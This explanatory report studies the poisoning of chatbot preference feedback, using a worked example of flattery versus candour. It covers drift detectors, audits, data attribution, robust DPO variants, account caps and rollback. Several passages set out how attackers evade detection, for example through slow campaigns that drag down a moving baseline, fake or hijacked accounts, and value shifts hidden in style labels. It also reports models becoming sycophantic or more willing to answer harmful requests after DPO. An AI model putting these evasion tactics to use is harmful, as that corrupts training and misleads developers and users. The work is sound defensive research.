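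The audit is slow to detect an attack if few of the sampled labels come from the targeted subject. Suppose the sample covers many subjects and poems make up only 1 per cent of it. The half-share attack on poems then lowers the overall figure by only 0.4 points, and the alarm takes about 100 rounds on average, but the preference flips in round 28. Testing 1,000 subjects separately would avoid this dilution, but it would produce about three false alarms per round, and many subjects would receive fewer than 400 labels in a round.

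Choosing the baseline is harder still. If honest opinion settles at 76 per cent, a test against 80 will keep raising alarms until someone changes the baseline. Comparing new labels with a moving average of past ones avoids this, but a slow attack can gradually lower the average too. If each new round makes up 5 per cent of the average, an attacker who lowers the share by 0.05 points per round keeps it only one point below the average. The share reaches 50 per cent after 600 rounds, or about four months of five-hour updates. During such an attack, the test would raise an alarm by chance roughly every 27 rounds, but each time the auditors would find a gap of about one point, which an ordinary change in taste could explain.

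### How attackers exploit drift detectors

Outside language models, developers mostly use drift detectors to decide when a model needs updating. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) explains that many detectors work in two stages. After a warning, the system starts training a new classifier on recent examples, and after a drift signal, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who triggers the drift signal can therefore make the system discard what it learned from honest data. A preference training system that automatically lowered γ whenever the labels seemed to drift would have the same weakness.

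Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker adds separate corrupted examples, such as ones with reversed labels. These don't set off a false drift alarm, but they can slow the system's adaptation to a real change or exaggerate it. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern, so filters that look for outliers or noise miss them. They can set off a false alarm, or misdirect or even cancel the system's adaptation to a real change. For a chatbot, a few raters who reverse labels on unrelated prompts would be making an instance-based attack, and a group that consistently rewards flattery would be making a concept-based one.

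An attacker can also aim to cause false alarms. Each one takes time from the people who check suspicious examples, even if they correctly identify the attack.

To measure the damage, Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples, from sources that included particle physics and network security. Each detector controlled when a decision-tree classifier updated. Randomly changing 5 to 25 per cent of the labels steadily reduced accuracy, often almost to the level of guessing. False concepts did more harm with far less data. The largest attack used 100 false concepts of 250 examples each, at most 2.5 per cent of a stream. Under these attacks, the classifier ended up doing worse than guessing with all five detectors.

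Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical examples. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors no longer helps predict the next batch. One safeguard reduces the influence of extreme examples and helped most against scattered poison. Another switches off inputs that look corrupted and helped most against false concepts. The detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. The size of its lead is hard to interpret because their formula for the robustness score measures lost accuracy, but they treat higher scores as better in their tables.

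This success depends on an assumption about how attackers behave. Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become more common as a stream continues, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. Bursts of 250 examples fit that description, but a campaign that supplies half the labels on a subject for six months does not.

### Does the change depend on the deployed model?

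Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, look for a different sign of an attack. Attackers who want to evade a classifier first study how it responds, so the change they cause depends on the classifier in use. Standard drift detectors ignore this dependence. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that developers can use it, because limiting what an attacker can learn also influences what the attack will look like.

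Suppose two features of a message both equal 1 in legitimate messages and 0 in malicious ones. If a filter uses both, an attacker who sends enough test messages will learn to set both to 1, making malicious messages look exactly like legitimate ones. If the filter uses only the first, no amount of testing will show the attacker whether the second matters.

Their detector therefore trains two classifiers on separate sets of features. One makes the decisions that users see, and the other stays hidden. An attacker who has learned to fool the visible classifier will often fail to fool the hidden one, so growing disagreement between the two suggests an attack. The system requests human labels only after this disagreement grows, then uses them to confirm the problem and retrain.

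In simulated attacks on four datasets, a classifier that never updated averaged 69 to 74 per cent accuracy. The new system achieved 85 to 97 per cent while asking people to label no more than 5 per cent of the examples. A system given every label achieved 94 to 98 per cent. An earlier detector by the same researchers, which did not account for an attacker, missed the attack on all four datasets. When five attacks followed one another, the new system detected all five, with at most two false alarms.

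In Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, the attackers tried to evade a trained classifier and did not poison its training data. The researchers also assumed that legitimate data stayed the same throughout, so they did not test whether the detector can tell an attack from an honest change.

A chatbot developer could adapt the idea by keeping a second reward model that learns only from paid raters and has no effect on the chatbot. Attackers could track their progress by questioning the chatbot, but they could not find out how the second model would score a response. If users' labels increasingly contradicted its scores, auditors would have reason to investigate, although honest users might have moved away from the paid raters' views.

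In preference training, a change that depends on the deployed model is weaker evidence of an attack, because honest raters also respond to what the current model writes. If the model becomes too blunt, many of them will start rewarding gentler answers.

### A limit on what the updates can reveal

Hu and Duan's proof about frequent attacks applies to learners that lose access to each batch of data, or task, after training on it. The developer's only defense is to choose how strongly to penalize movement in each direction away from the model's previous version. Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, and shifted if it moves the average of the data instead of only adding noise.

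The proof uses a model that consists of a single number w, its estimate of a fixed true value. In the haiku example, this could be the percentage of people who prefer candour. Each update mixes the old estimate with the new data:

new w = c · old w + (1 − c) · (new data)

A stronger penalty makes c larger, up to a limit of 1, and the developer may choose a different c for each task. A constant c gives the exponential discount that arises when a model trains only on each round's new labels.

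An attacker might shift the data by the same amount Δ in every task. If the product of the c values shrinks towards zero, the influence of the starting point fades and the model's average error approaches Δ. Otherwise, part of the model's initial error remains permanently, even without an attacker. Any sequence of penalties that lets the model learn fully from honest data therefore also lets the attacker move its average error towards Δ. With c at 0.95 and a shift of 10 points, a model that starts at the true value is off by 6.4 points after 20 tasks and by 9.9 after 100.

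Hu and Duan's formal proof supports a narrower claim than their explanation that such attacks can look the same as legitimate change. In its example, the true value never changes and the attacker poisons every task, so there is no honest change to mistake for an attack. The theorem shows that for some problems, no choice of penalties guarantees convergence to the truth. It doesn't show that every frequent attack succeeds, and an error of Δ may be small enough to tolerate. The developer in the theorem also has no stored data, no trusted raters and no record of who supplied each label, so the result leaves open whether such evidence could expose an attack.

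Infrequent attacks are easier to catch because a poisoned task differs from its neighbours. A large update is ambiguous by itself, since it could come from a poisoned task or from an honest one that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan's comparison of the last two updates avoids this problem. For a single number and a constant c, their score reduces to the size of

(latest update − c · previous update) / (1 − c) = latest data − previous data

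If the score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates because it can't identify which of the two tasks the attacker poisoned. For linear models, a version with a threshold derived from theory limits the final error to an amount proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. If K stays fixed, this limit shrinks as training continues, but doubling K for a given T quadruples it.

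The formula also shows what the defence would miss in the haiku example. The half-share attack moves the labels by 40 points in its first round, which would trigger an alarm. The system would then restore the earlier model and start comparing new tasks with each other. If the attacker kept the same share, those tasks would look alike and the system would accept them. An attacker who increased their share gradually might never trigger an alarm.

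### Evidence from outside the labels

Account records can expose a crude attack. If accounts opened in the past month favour flattery by four to one while older accounts still favour candour by the same margin, fake accounts are a likely explanation. More careful attackers use accounts with a genuine history, as the webmail spammers did when they voted from compromised accounts. Auditors would then have to look for groups of accounts that act alike.

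How widely a change has spread also provides some evidence. If candour loses support among people who use different languages and ask for different kinds of help, a single organised group is less likely to be the cause. A change confined to one group is harder to interpret, because an honest change may also start in one place. For example, a public dispute about harsh AI marking in one country's schools could alter opinion only there.

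An independently sampled panel is probably the best single check, because attackers can't volunteer for it. The developer would pay randomly chosen people to judge the same pairs that users had rated. Since the panel may differ from active users for innocent reasons, the auditors should compare how far each group has moved as well as where it stands. With 400 judgements before the change and 400 after it, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a movement has to reach 8 or 9 points to stand out clearly. Detecting a 3-point movement equally well would take about 3,200 judgements each time.

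Auditors can also ask raters for their reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared raters' written explanations with differences that software had found between pairs of answers without using those explanations. In 60.4 per cent of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four main differences found. The rate was 33.3 per cent for four differences chosen at random from those the software had not found in the pair. Reasons are therefore informative, but many honest ones won't match, and an attacker could use a language model to write plausible ones.

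If attacks are rare, a single check will mostly flag honest changes. Suppose one alarm in 50 comes from an attack, and a check flags 90 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of honest changes. If the check flags an alarm, the chance of an attack is 16 per cent. If a second, independent check with the same rates also flags it, the chance rises to 62 per cent, and with a third it reaches 94 per cent. These rates are invented, and real checks would add less because their errors overlap. For instance, a group of enthusiastic new users might look suspicious both in the account records and in the spread across groups.

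### Tools for reading preference data

Auditors need to know what the labels reward as well as how many have changed. Movva and colleagues developed a tool that describes what the labels reward without a prepared list of values. It converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network to express the result as a few recurring differences. A language model describes each difference in words. A regression then estimates how much each difference affects an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

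They applied it to seven public datasets, with results such as these:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Is definite and unqualified | +8 points |
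| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |

The preference for optimism without criticism is close to a preference for flattery, and it appeared in a dataset that is not known to have been attacked. Auditors who found the same preference in a batch of new labels therefore could not treat it as proof of manipulation. They would need to compare the batch with earlier results, using the same features each time, so that any change in the description came from the labels and not from a newly trained tool.

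The tool also shows which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are flattering, the labels can't show whether people prefer candour. A fall in the number of pairs that differ in candour would therefore be a warning sign, even if the labels looked stable.

This analysis can still miss things because its features capture about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and it excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) presents a related method that compresses preference data into a short set of written principles, which can also help reveal raters' biases.

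Other tools start from a behaviour and search for the labels that caused it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, examined an open model, OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers represented the change in behaviour as a direction in the model's internal activity, then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction.

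Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, and reversing their labels reduced it by 78 per cent. Leaving out the data from four of the 20 language models that had written the answers reduced it most, by 84 per cent. A chatbot developer might likewise learn more by examining groups of accounts than by judging each label separately. Searching the whole dataset cost about $30, so auditors could afford to do it often. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on two public datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, also made models more willing to answer harmful queries, and again traces the problem to individual examples.

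As far as anyone knows, nobody planted these examples as an attack, so finding the responsible labels doesn't reveal a motive. A label isn't suspicious just because it looks wrong, either. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of preference data is noisy, so 1,000 hostile labels in a round of 100,000 could be hidden among tens of thousands of honest mistakes.

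Tracing may work much less well for broad values. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 example answers. They then looked for the examples behind seven habits, including leaning liberal and telling users their feelings were valid. Except for refusal, removing the 10 per cent of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit generally did no better than removing 10 per cent at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used it as often as before. Training on coding problems alone also produced a liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned many of these habits as part of a general assistant persona, which almost any chat training would bring out.

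Their methods did work when the cause was concentrated. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it behaved badly in general. A language model asked to judge the examples found 97 per cent of the bad ones, and removing what it flagged eliminated the behaviour. An attack that uses similar prompts and answers might be just as easy to trace. One that strengthens an existing tendency to flatter could be much harder to trace. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and preference training may behave differently.

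Reinforcement learning adds further difficulties. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a small model by rewarding a nonsense word, then tested whether standard tracing methods could find the responsible answers. The methods seemed to succeed at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the habit, did about as well. Results for individual answers changed between runs with identical settings. Nautiyal also cites a 2026 finding by Blank and colleagues that sycophancy was spread throughout a preference dataset, so filtering it out would have meant removing much of the data.

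### When the campaign is sincere

Suppose an association of writing teachers sends its members a letter asking them to mark down chatbots that praise weak essays. Within two weeks, 5,000 teachers do so, each using their own account and giving an honest opinion. Their labels arrive suddenly, concern one subject and agree with one another, and many of the reasons they give repeat the letter. Most checks that would expose an attack would also flag these teachers.

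The usual definition of data poisoning doesn't separate the cases, because the teachers are also adding data to make the model behave as they want. The teachers differ in that they are real people who mean what they say and don't pretend to be more numerous than they are. Acting openly is not enough to make the difference, since the Reddit users who spread the story that Donald Trump had died of rabies also organised in public, but posted a claim they knew to be false.

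Sincere labels can still misrepresent users as a whole. If the teachers are 1 per cent of the people who ask for help with essays but supply half the labels, the model will mostly learn what teachers want. A panel would reveal this gap. The developer could then limit the total weight of the teachers' labels without deleting them or treating the teachers as attackers.

A panel can also be wrong, especially about a small group's experience. If speakers of a minority language report that a word the chatbot uses is an insult, a random panel of 400 people may include nobody who knows the word. The auditors could show the panel the campaign's reasons and ask again. If many members changed their minds, the developer would have good reason to follow the campaign, even though it was organised.

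An attack can also cause a real change in values. If a poisoned model flatters people for months, some may come to expect praise and rate candid answers lower. Those ratings would be sincere, a panel of users would confirm them, and they might continue after the attackers had left. Behdin and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems that alter the tastes they are meant to predict, which suggests that this concern is realistic, although those are a different kind of system.

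A developer could test whether the model caused such a change by keeping a random group of users on an older version and later asking both groups to judge the same pairs. If only users of the newer version came to prefer flattery, that version would be the likely cause. The developer would still have to decide whether to respect the new preference.

The developer has already decided what some of the model's values should be. OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats the flattering haiku review as a violation even if users enjoy it, so a shift towards flattery would conflict with OpenAI's policy whether attackers, users or the model had started it. The cause matters more for preferences that a developer wants to follow, such as how formal or playful answers should be.

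## Which training and data rules limit the damage, and what do they cost?

An audit can show that feedback has changed without showing why, so a developer also needs rules that limit how much any group can change the model. These rules limit the influence of honest users as well as attackers, and their main drawback is usually that the model adapts more slowly.

### Why the attacker's share matters more than γ

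In Kloft and Laskov's model, a steady attacker who supplies a share ν of the training data can shift the model's centre by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii. Cutting ν from 10 to 5 per cent lowers that limit from 0.11 to 0.05 radii. A longer memory leaves the limit unchanged and only slows the attacker's approach to it.

In the haiku example, where 80 per cent of honest raters prefer candour, an attacker needs more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. With 100 rounds of data, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the shortest successful attack from 10 rounds to 28. Keeping the attacker below 37.5 per cent of the labels in every round stops the attack at any γ and on any schedule, because the attacker's share of the total weight can't exceed their largest share of a single round. The limit has to be lower when honest raters are more evenly divided.

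### Caps, prices and invitations

The simplest limit is a cap on labels per account. Without one, the 4,600 forum members who each submit ten labels a week supply 82 per cent of the new labels on a subject that receives 10,000 honest ones a week. If each account may submit only one label per subject per week, and the honest labels came from 10,000 different people, the group's share falls to 32 per cent and it never succeeds. But if the honest labels came from 5,000 enthusiasts who submitted two each, the cap would also cut the honest labels to 5,000, and the group would still supply 48 per cent.

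An attacker can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts, so the cap's value depends on what an account costs. If each account gets one label, an attacker needs just over 60,000 accounts to outweigh 100,000 honest users. Those accounts would cost about $900 at the 2010 price of $15 per thousand Hotmail accounts. Counting only labels from paying subscribers would raise the cost to $1.2 million a month if a subscription were, say, $20 a month, but the model would then learn only from people who can afford one. Neither rule stops an attacker who votes through hijacked accounts, as the webmail spammers did.

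Developers can also choose the raters instead of letting them volunteer. Suppose the forum's 4,600 members are among a million users, and the developer invites 10,000 users at random to judge a pair. About 46 members will be invited. If all of them respond but only 5 per cent of other users do, the members supply 8.5 per cent of the labels. At those response rates, an attacker would need about 3 per cent of all accounts to supply more than 37.5 per cent of the labels. If everyone responded, the attacker would need more than 37.5 per cent of accounts, so paying people to answer improves security as well as providing more data. The drawback of random invitations is that 10,000 of them produce only about 540 labels, and very few of those will come from people who know a rare subject.

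### Weighting raters by reputation

A developer might give more weight to raters who have proved reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates the correct label for each pair of responses and the reliability of each rater, then uses the reliability scores to control how much each label affects training. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method needs several people to judge the same pair. Few public datasets offer this, and it rarely happens when users rate their own conversations.

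*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) goes further and lets a rater's trust score become negative, so that the system learns the opposite of what that rater says. The system can then learn from a hostile minority's labels. But if hostile raters outnumber honest ones, it can learn the reversed goal and start inverting the honest labels. The paper also warns that inverting a dissenter's labels can override a legitimate minority view. In the haiku example, the fifth of honest users who enjoy flattery would look just like attackers.

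Even a milder filter can change the overall preferences in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give judgements without having a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A coordinated group would probably pass such a filter, since its members all follow the same instructions.

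### Training methods that tolerate reversed labels

If hostile labels do get in, the loss function can limit their effect. An older variant of DPO, rDPO, assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being wrong and corrects for it:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · (loss for the recorded label) − ε · (loss for the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, random errors then cancel out. An attacker's errors aren't random, so Yang and colleagues designed two methods for chosen reversals. Both score each pair by how much reversing its label would change the pair's pull, which is most when the two answers differ sharply. Trim-K drops the K highest-scoring pairs out of N and averages the ordinary DPO loss over the rest:

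loss = (sum of the DPO losses of the kept pairs) / (N − K)

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r among the top K a weight of e^(−(K+1−r)/τ), where τ sets how gently the weights fall. Neither method identifies which labels are false.

For any set of at most K reversed labels, Yang and colleagues prove that the total pull on the model under Trim-K differs from the pull of clean data under ordinary DPO by no more than

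(error from dropping honest pairs) + K·δ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the kept pairs. They also show that the trained model then stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, provided that its scores are linear in the answers' features and that training stays in a bounded region. The guarantee helps most when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest. If 30 per cent of labels are false and every pair has the same score, trimming actually raises the attack term from 0.30 to 0.43 times that score.

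The main experiment reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels from Reddit votes. The table shows how far each trained model ended up from one trained on clean labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. In some rows, training included a quadratic penalty for moving the parameters away from the reference model. WDPO is a variant of DPO designed to handle shifts in preferences, not attacks.

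| Method | Random reversals | Reversals on the highest-scoring pairs | Reversals aimed at a chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

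The method that worked best against random mistakes did worst against a planned attack. Trimming alone also did worse than ordinary DPO against the planned attack, because it dropped only 42 per cent of the reversed pairs. Most of the improvement in the last column came from the penalty, and adding Trim-K reduced the remaining distance from the clean model by about 9 per cent.

These defences also distort the model when nobody attacks. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the model 0.069 from where it should have been. When the developer wrongly expected 30 per cent of labels to be false, Trim-K moved it 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5 per cent of labels reversed, every method with the penalty ended up farther from the clean model than undefended DPO did. A 5 per cent attack is more plausible than a 30 per cent one, which Yang and colleagues describe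 as a severe stress test.

Trimming high-scoring pairs may also weaken training on a value like candour. The pairs that teach candour best set a candid reply against an openly flattering one, and those pairs probably have high scores.

### Does a guarantee survive the discount?

Yang and colleagues' budget K counts labels, as the budgets in most such guarantees do. In a run of 100 rounds of 1,000 labels each, an attacker who reverses every label in the newest round controls 1 per cent of the labels but, at γ = 0.95, 5 per cent of the weight. The bound for Soft-Trim-K already uses the weighted total of the attacked pairs, so it extends to weights based on age. If all pairs have equal scores and nothing is trimmed, the attack term rises from 0.01 to 0.05 times the score. The guarantee still holds but is five times weaker. A developer who discounts old data therefore has to state the budget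 as a share of the weight.

The repaired method ranks pairs by weight times score. If all pairs have the same score, the 10,000 highest-ranked pairs are those from the ten newest rounds. Dropping them produces the same model the developer would have trained ten rounds earlier, so the defence only delays the effect of new data.

Wang and Feizi's method takes a vote among 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data, so an attack that lasts seven months can change at most seven votes, however many labels it contains. A majority of 20 to 4 would still hold at 13 to 11. A chatbot developer could apply this to reward models, which only compare two answers, although nobody appears to have tested it. The vote also delays honest changes of opinion. If all 24 models agreed before such a change, it would need 13 months to win the vote.

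### Medians and the incentive to exaggerate

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they can only pick one of two answers. Someone who mildly prefers candour might honestly choose the candid answer about 70 per cent of the time, but by choosing it every time they appear to care much more. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this kind of misreporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting. Existing methods are not strategyproof, and in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

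Complete protection can greatly reduce how well the model satisfies raters. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or choose between two fixed options.

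Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. They fit a separate reward for each rater, take the median weight across raters for each feature of the answers, and choose the model that does best under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. If five raters' labels imply weights on candour of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10, the mean is about −1.2 but the median is 1.0. A rater's potential gain from misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from that rater, so halving it takes four times as many labels per rater. This suits a paid workforce better than users who give feedback only occasionally. The theory also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently.

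*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for feedback given as simple clicks. If raters are fully decisive, meaning they can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by vote.

But strategyproofness only removes the incentive to lie. A group that truly wants a flattering chatbot can report its preference honestly from 60,000 accounts, and a median counts each account as a separate person. So these methods work only when combined with limits on accounts.

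### Rejecting data that worsens a trusted test

Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter defence, Reject On Negative Impact, screens each new training example by its effect on test results, regardless of who sent it. With only 20 other messages in each training set, adding any message from the broad attack reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8. Ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two.

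One label among 100,000 would not stand out the way one message among 20 does, so a developer would have to test labels in batches, perhaps by groups of accounts that behave alike, and reject a batch if training on it made the model less candid about known flaws. This would miss damage to anything the test didn't cover, as with the narrow attack on the spam filter. It would also reject the writing teachers' campaign if the test rewarded gentle marking, so whoever writes the test decides which changes of opinion count as damage.

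### Waiting, and keeping some weight on the past

A developer can hold new labels back for several rounds before training on them. This gives auditors time to find the campaign while it is still harmless, though it doesn't reduce the attacker's share and achieves nothing if they never notice the campaign. Wang and Feizi similarly suggest that slowing an attack down gives detection methods more data to work with. At γ = 0.95, the influence-weighted average age of labels in a long history is 19 rounds, and a ten-round delay raises it to 29. That delay lasts ten weeks with weekly updates but only about two days with five-hour ones. Cursor's method rules out even a short delay, because it needs feedback on the version it is updating.

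Another option is to guarantee old, trusted labels a minimum share of the total weight, however much new feedback arrives. The table covers the case where 80 per cent of the old labels favour candour and an attack or a change of opinion lasts long enough for its labels to make up the rest of the weight.

| Weight reserved for old labels | Attacker's share of new labels needed to flip the preference | Honest support for candour below which the model follows opinion |
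|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 20% |
| 62.5% | 100% | never |

The last two columns describe the same labels. A reserve large enough to outweigh new feedback when an attacker controls all of it will also outweigh new feedback when the public is unanimous.

Hu and Duan's image experiments give some evidence on whether stored data helps. When an attacker shifted 10 of 100 tasks, a method that mixes clean stored examples into each update withstood the attack better than a method that only penalizes change. When the attacker instead poisoned tasks frequently with noise that had no consistent direction, the method with stored examples did significantly worse. Stored examples help only if they are clean. If a developer fills the archive during an unnoticed campaign, the archive will keep the attacker's labels from fading.

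### Standards that feedback cannot move

Keeping the reference model fixed limits how far feedback can move the model in total. The penalty in Yang and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, but it made the model perform worse on clean data because it held the model near an imperfect reference.

Written principles can also serve as an anchor, but giving them a fixed weight is not enough by itself. Suppose a judge that applies the developer's principles has 80 per cent of the weight and scores the candid reply 1 point higher than the flattering one, while a reward model trained on user feedback has the other 20 per cent. If attackers push support for flattery to 99 per cent of the labels, the reward model's fitted gap grows to 4.6 points, and flattery wins by 0.92 to 0.80 after weighting. Capping that gap at 3 points would leave candour ahead by 0.2. This protection fails where the principles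 don't cover the case, or if the developer also trains the judge on user feedback.

Developers need to decide which matters feedback should be able to change. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. The paper recommends splitting judgements into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. A developer might decide that raters have authority over how formal a chatbot sounds, but that on candour they only help to apply a standard already set.

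Each dimension could then have its own update speed. With 100 rounds of data, an attacker who controls all new labels could flip a style preference in 5 rounds at γ = 0.9, but would need 28 rounds to flip a value preference at γ = 0.99. The best speed can differ widely between subjects. On Wang and Feizi's news headlines, training on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month cut accuracy on world news from 59 to 26 per cent, but raised it on travel from 52 to 62 per cent.

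Training that updates style faster than values is vulnerable where the two overlap. Labels that reward a warm tone may also teach flattery, so an attacker would try to change the model's values through the style labels.

### Undoing an attack

If these limits fail, the developer can return to a stored earlier version, or checkpoint. Storage is manageable, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and keeping every version from a year of five-hour updates would take roughly 245 terabytes. Choosing which version to restore is harder. Hu and Duan's defence stores only the most recent states and discards the last two updates after an alarm, which suits a burst. But if an audit uncovers a half-share attack in its thirteenth week, restoring the last clean version discards everything the model properly learned in those 13 weeks. A saboteur might also set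 off alarms deliberately to keep a model out of date.

A rollback leaves the hostile labels in the dataset, so the developer also has to retrain without them, but doesn't have to find every one. Suppose half of the labels on a subject are hostile, and a filter removes half of those along with 10 per cent of the honest ones. The attacker's share falls from 50 to 36 per cent, just below the 37.5 per cent needed to hold the haiku. If the filter catches 90 per cent of hostile labels, the share falls to 10 per cent. These figures assume that the filter removes honest labels evenly. A filter that mostly removes honest praise for flattery would push the model too far the other way.

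Retraining is much harder for a model that learns continuously. The developer has to restart from a version from before the attack and repeat every later update, but those updates used feedback that users gave to poisoned versions. Some of that feedback compares two flattering answers, so it provides no evidence about candour. A method like Cursor's can't use any of the later feedback to train the restored version.

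### What a resistant model gets wrong

If honest support for candour falls from 80 to 20 per cent and stays there, a model with a long training history follows after 14 rounds at γ = 0.95, but after 69 at γ = 0.99, which is well over a year of weekly updates. Until then, the slower model gives most people what they no longer want. If the old value was a mistake, such as using an insulting term that the developer had thought neutral, the delay does direct harm. A fixed principle could keep the mistake in place indefinitely.

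Rules that resist poisoning also shift power to whoever sets the standard. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one way to make a voting rule impossible for voters to manipulate is to let a single voter decide. A developer who fixes the reference model, writes the trusted test and chooses which raters count as reliable is close to being that voter. An employee who wanted to change the model's values could then alter a few documents instead of faking thousands of labels. Publishing the principles and having an independently chosen panel review them on a schedule would reduce this danger, but attackers would then try to influence the review.

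Fast learning can also be a defence. In the earlier example of an attacker with 65 per cent of the weight, the discount let honest raters restore candour in 11 rounds instead of 74. It also helps when the developer caused the problem, as with OpenAI's flattering update, as long as honest users notice the problem and still see candid answers they can reward. But fast repair does little for someone who has already acted on bad advice, and it fails if the attackers stay.

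A developer could try to keep some of this benefit by immediately releasing updates that move candour back towards its launch level and delaying those that move it away until they have been reviewed. Damage would then be quicker to repair than to cause, but honest opinion would always move the model away from the developer's original choice more slowly than back towards it.
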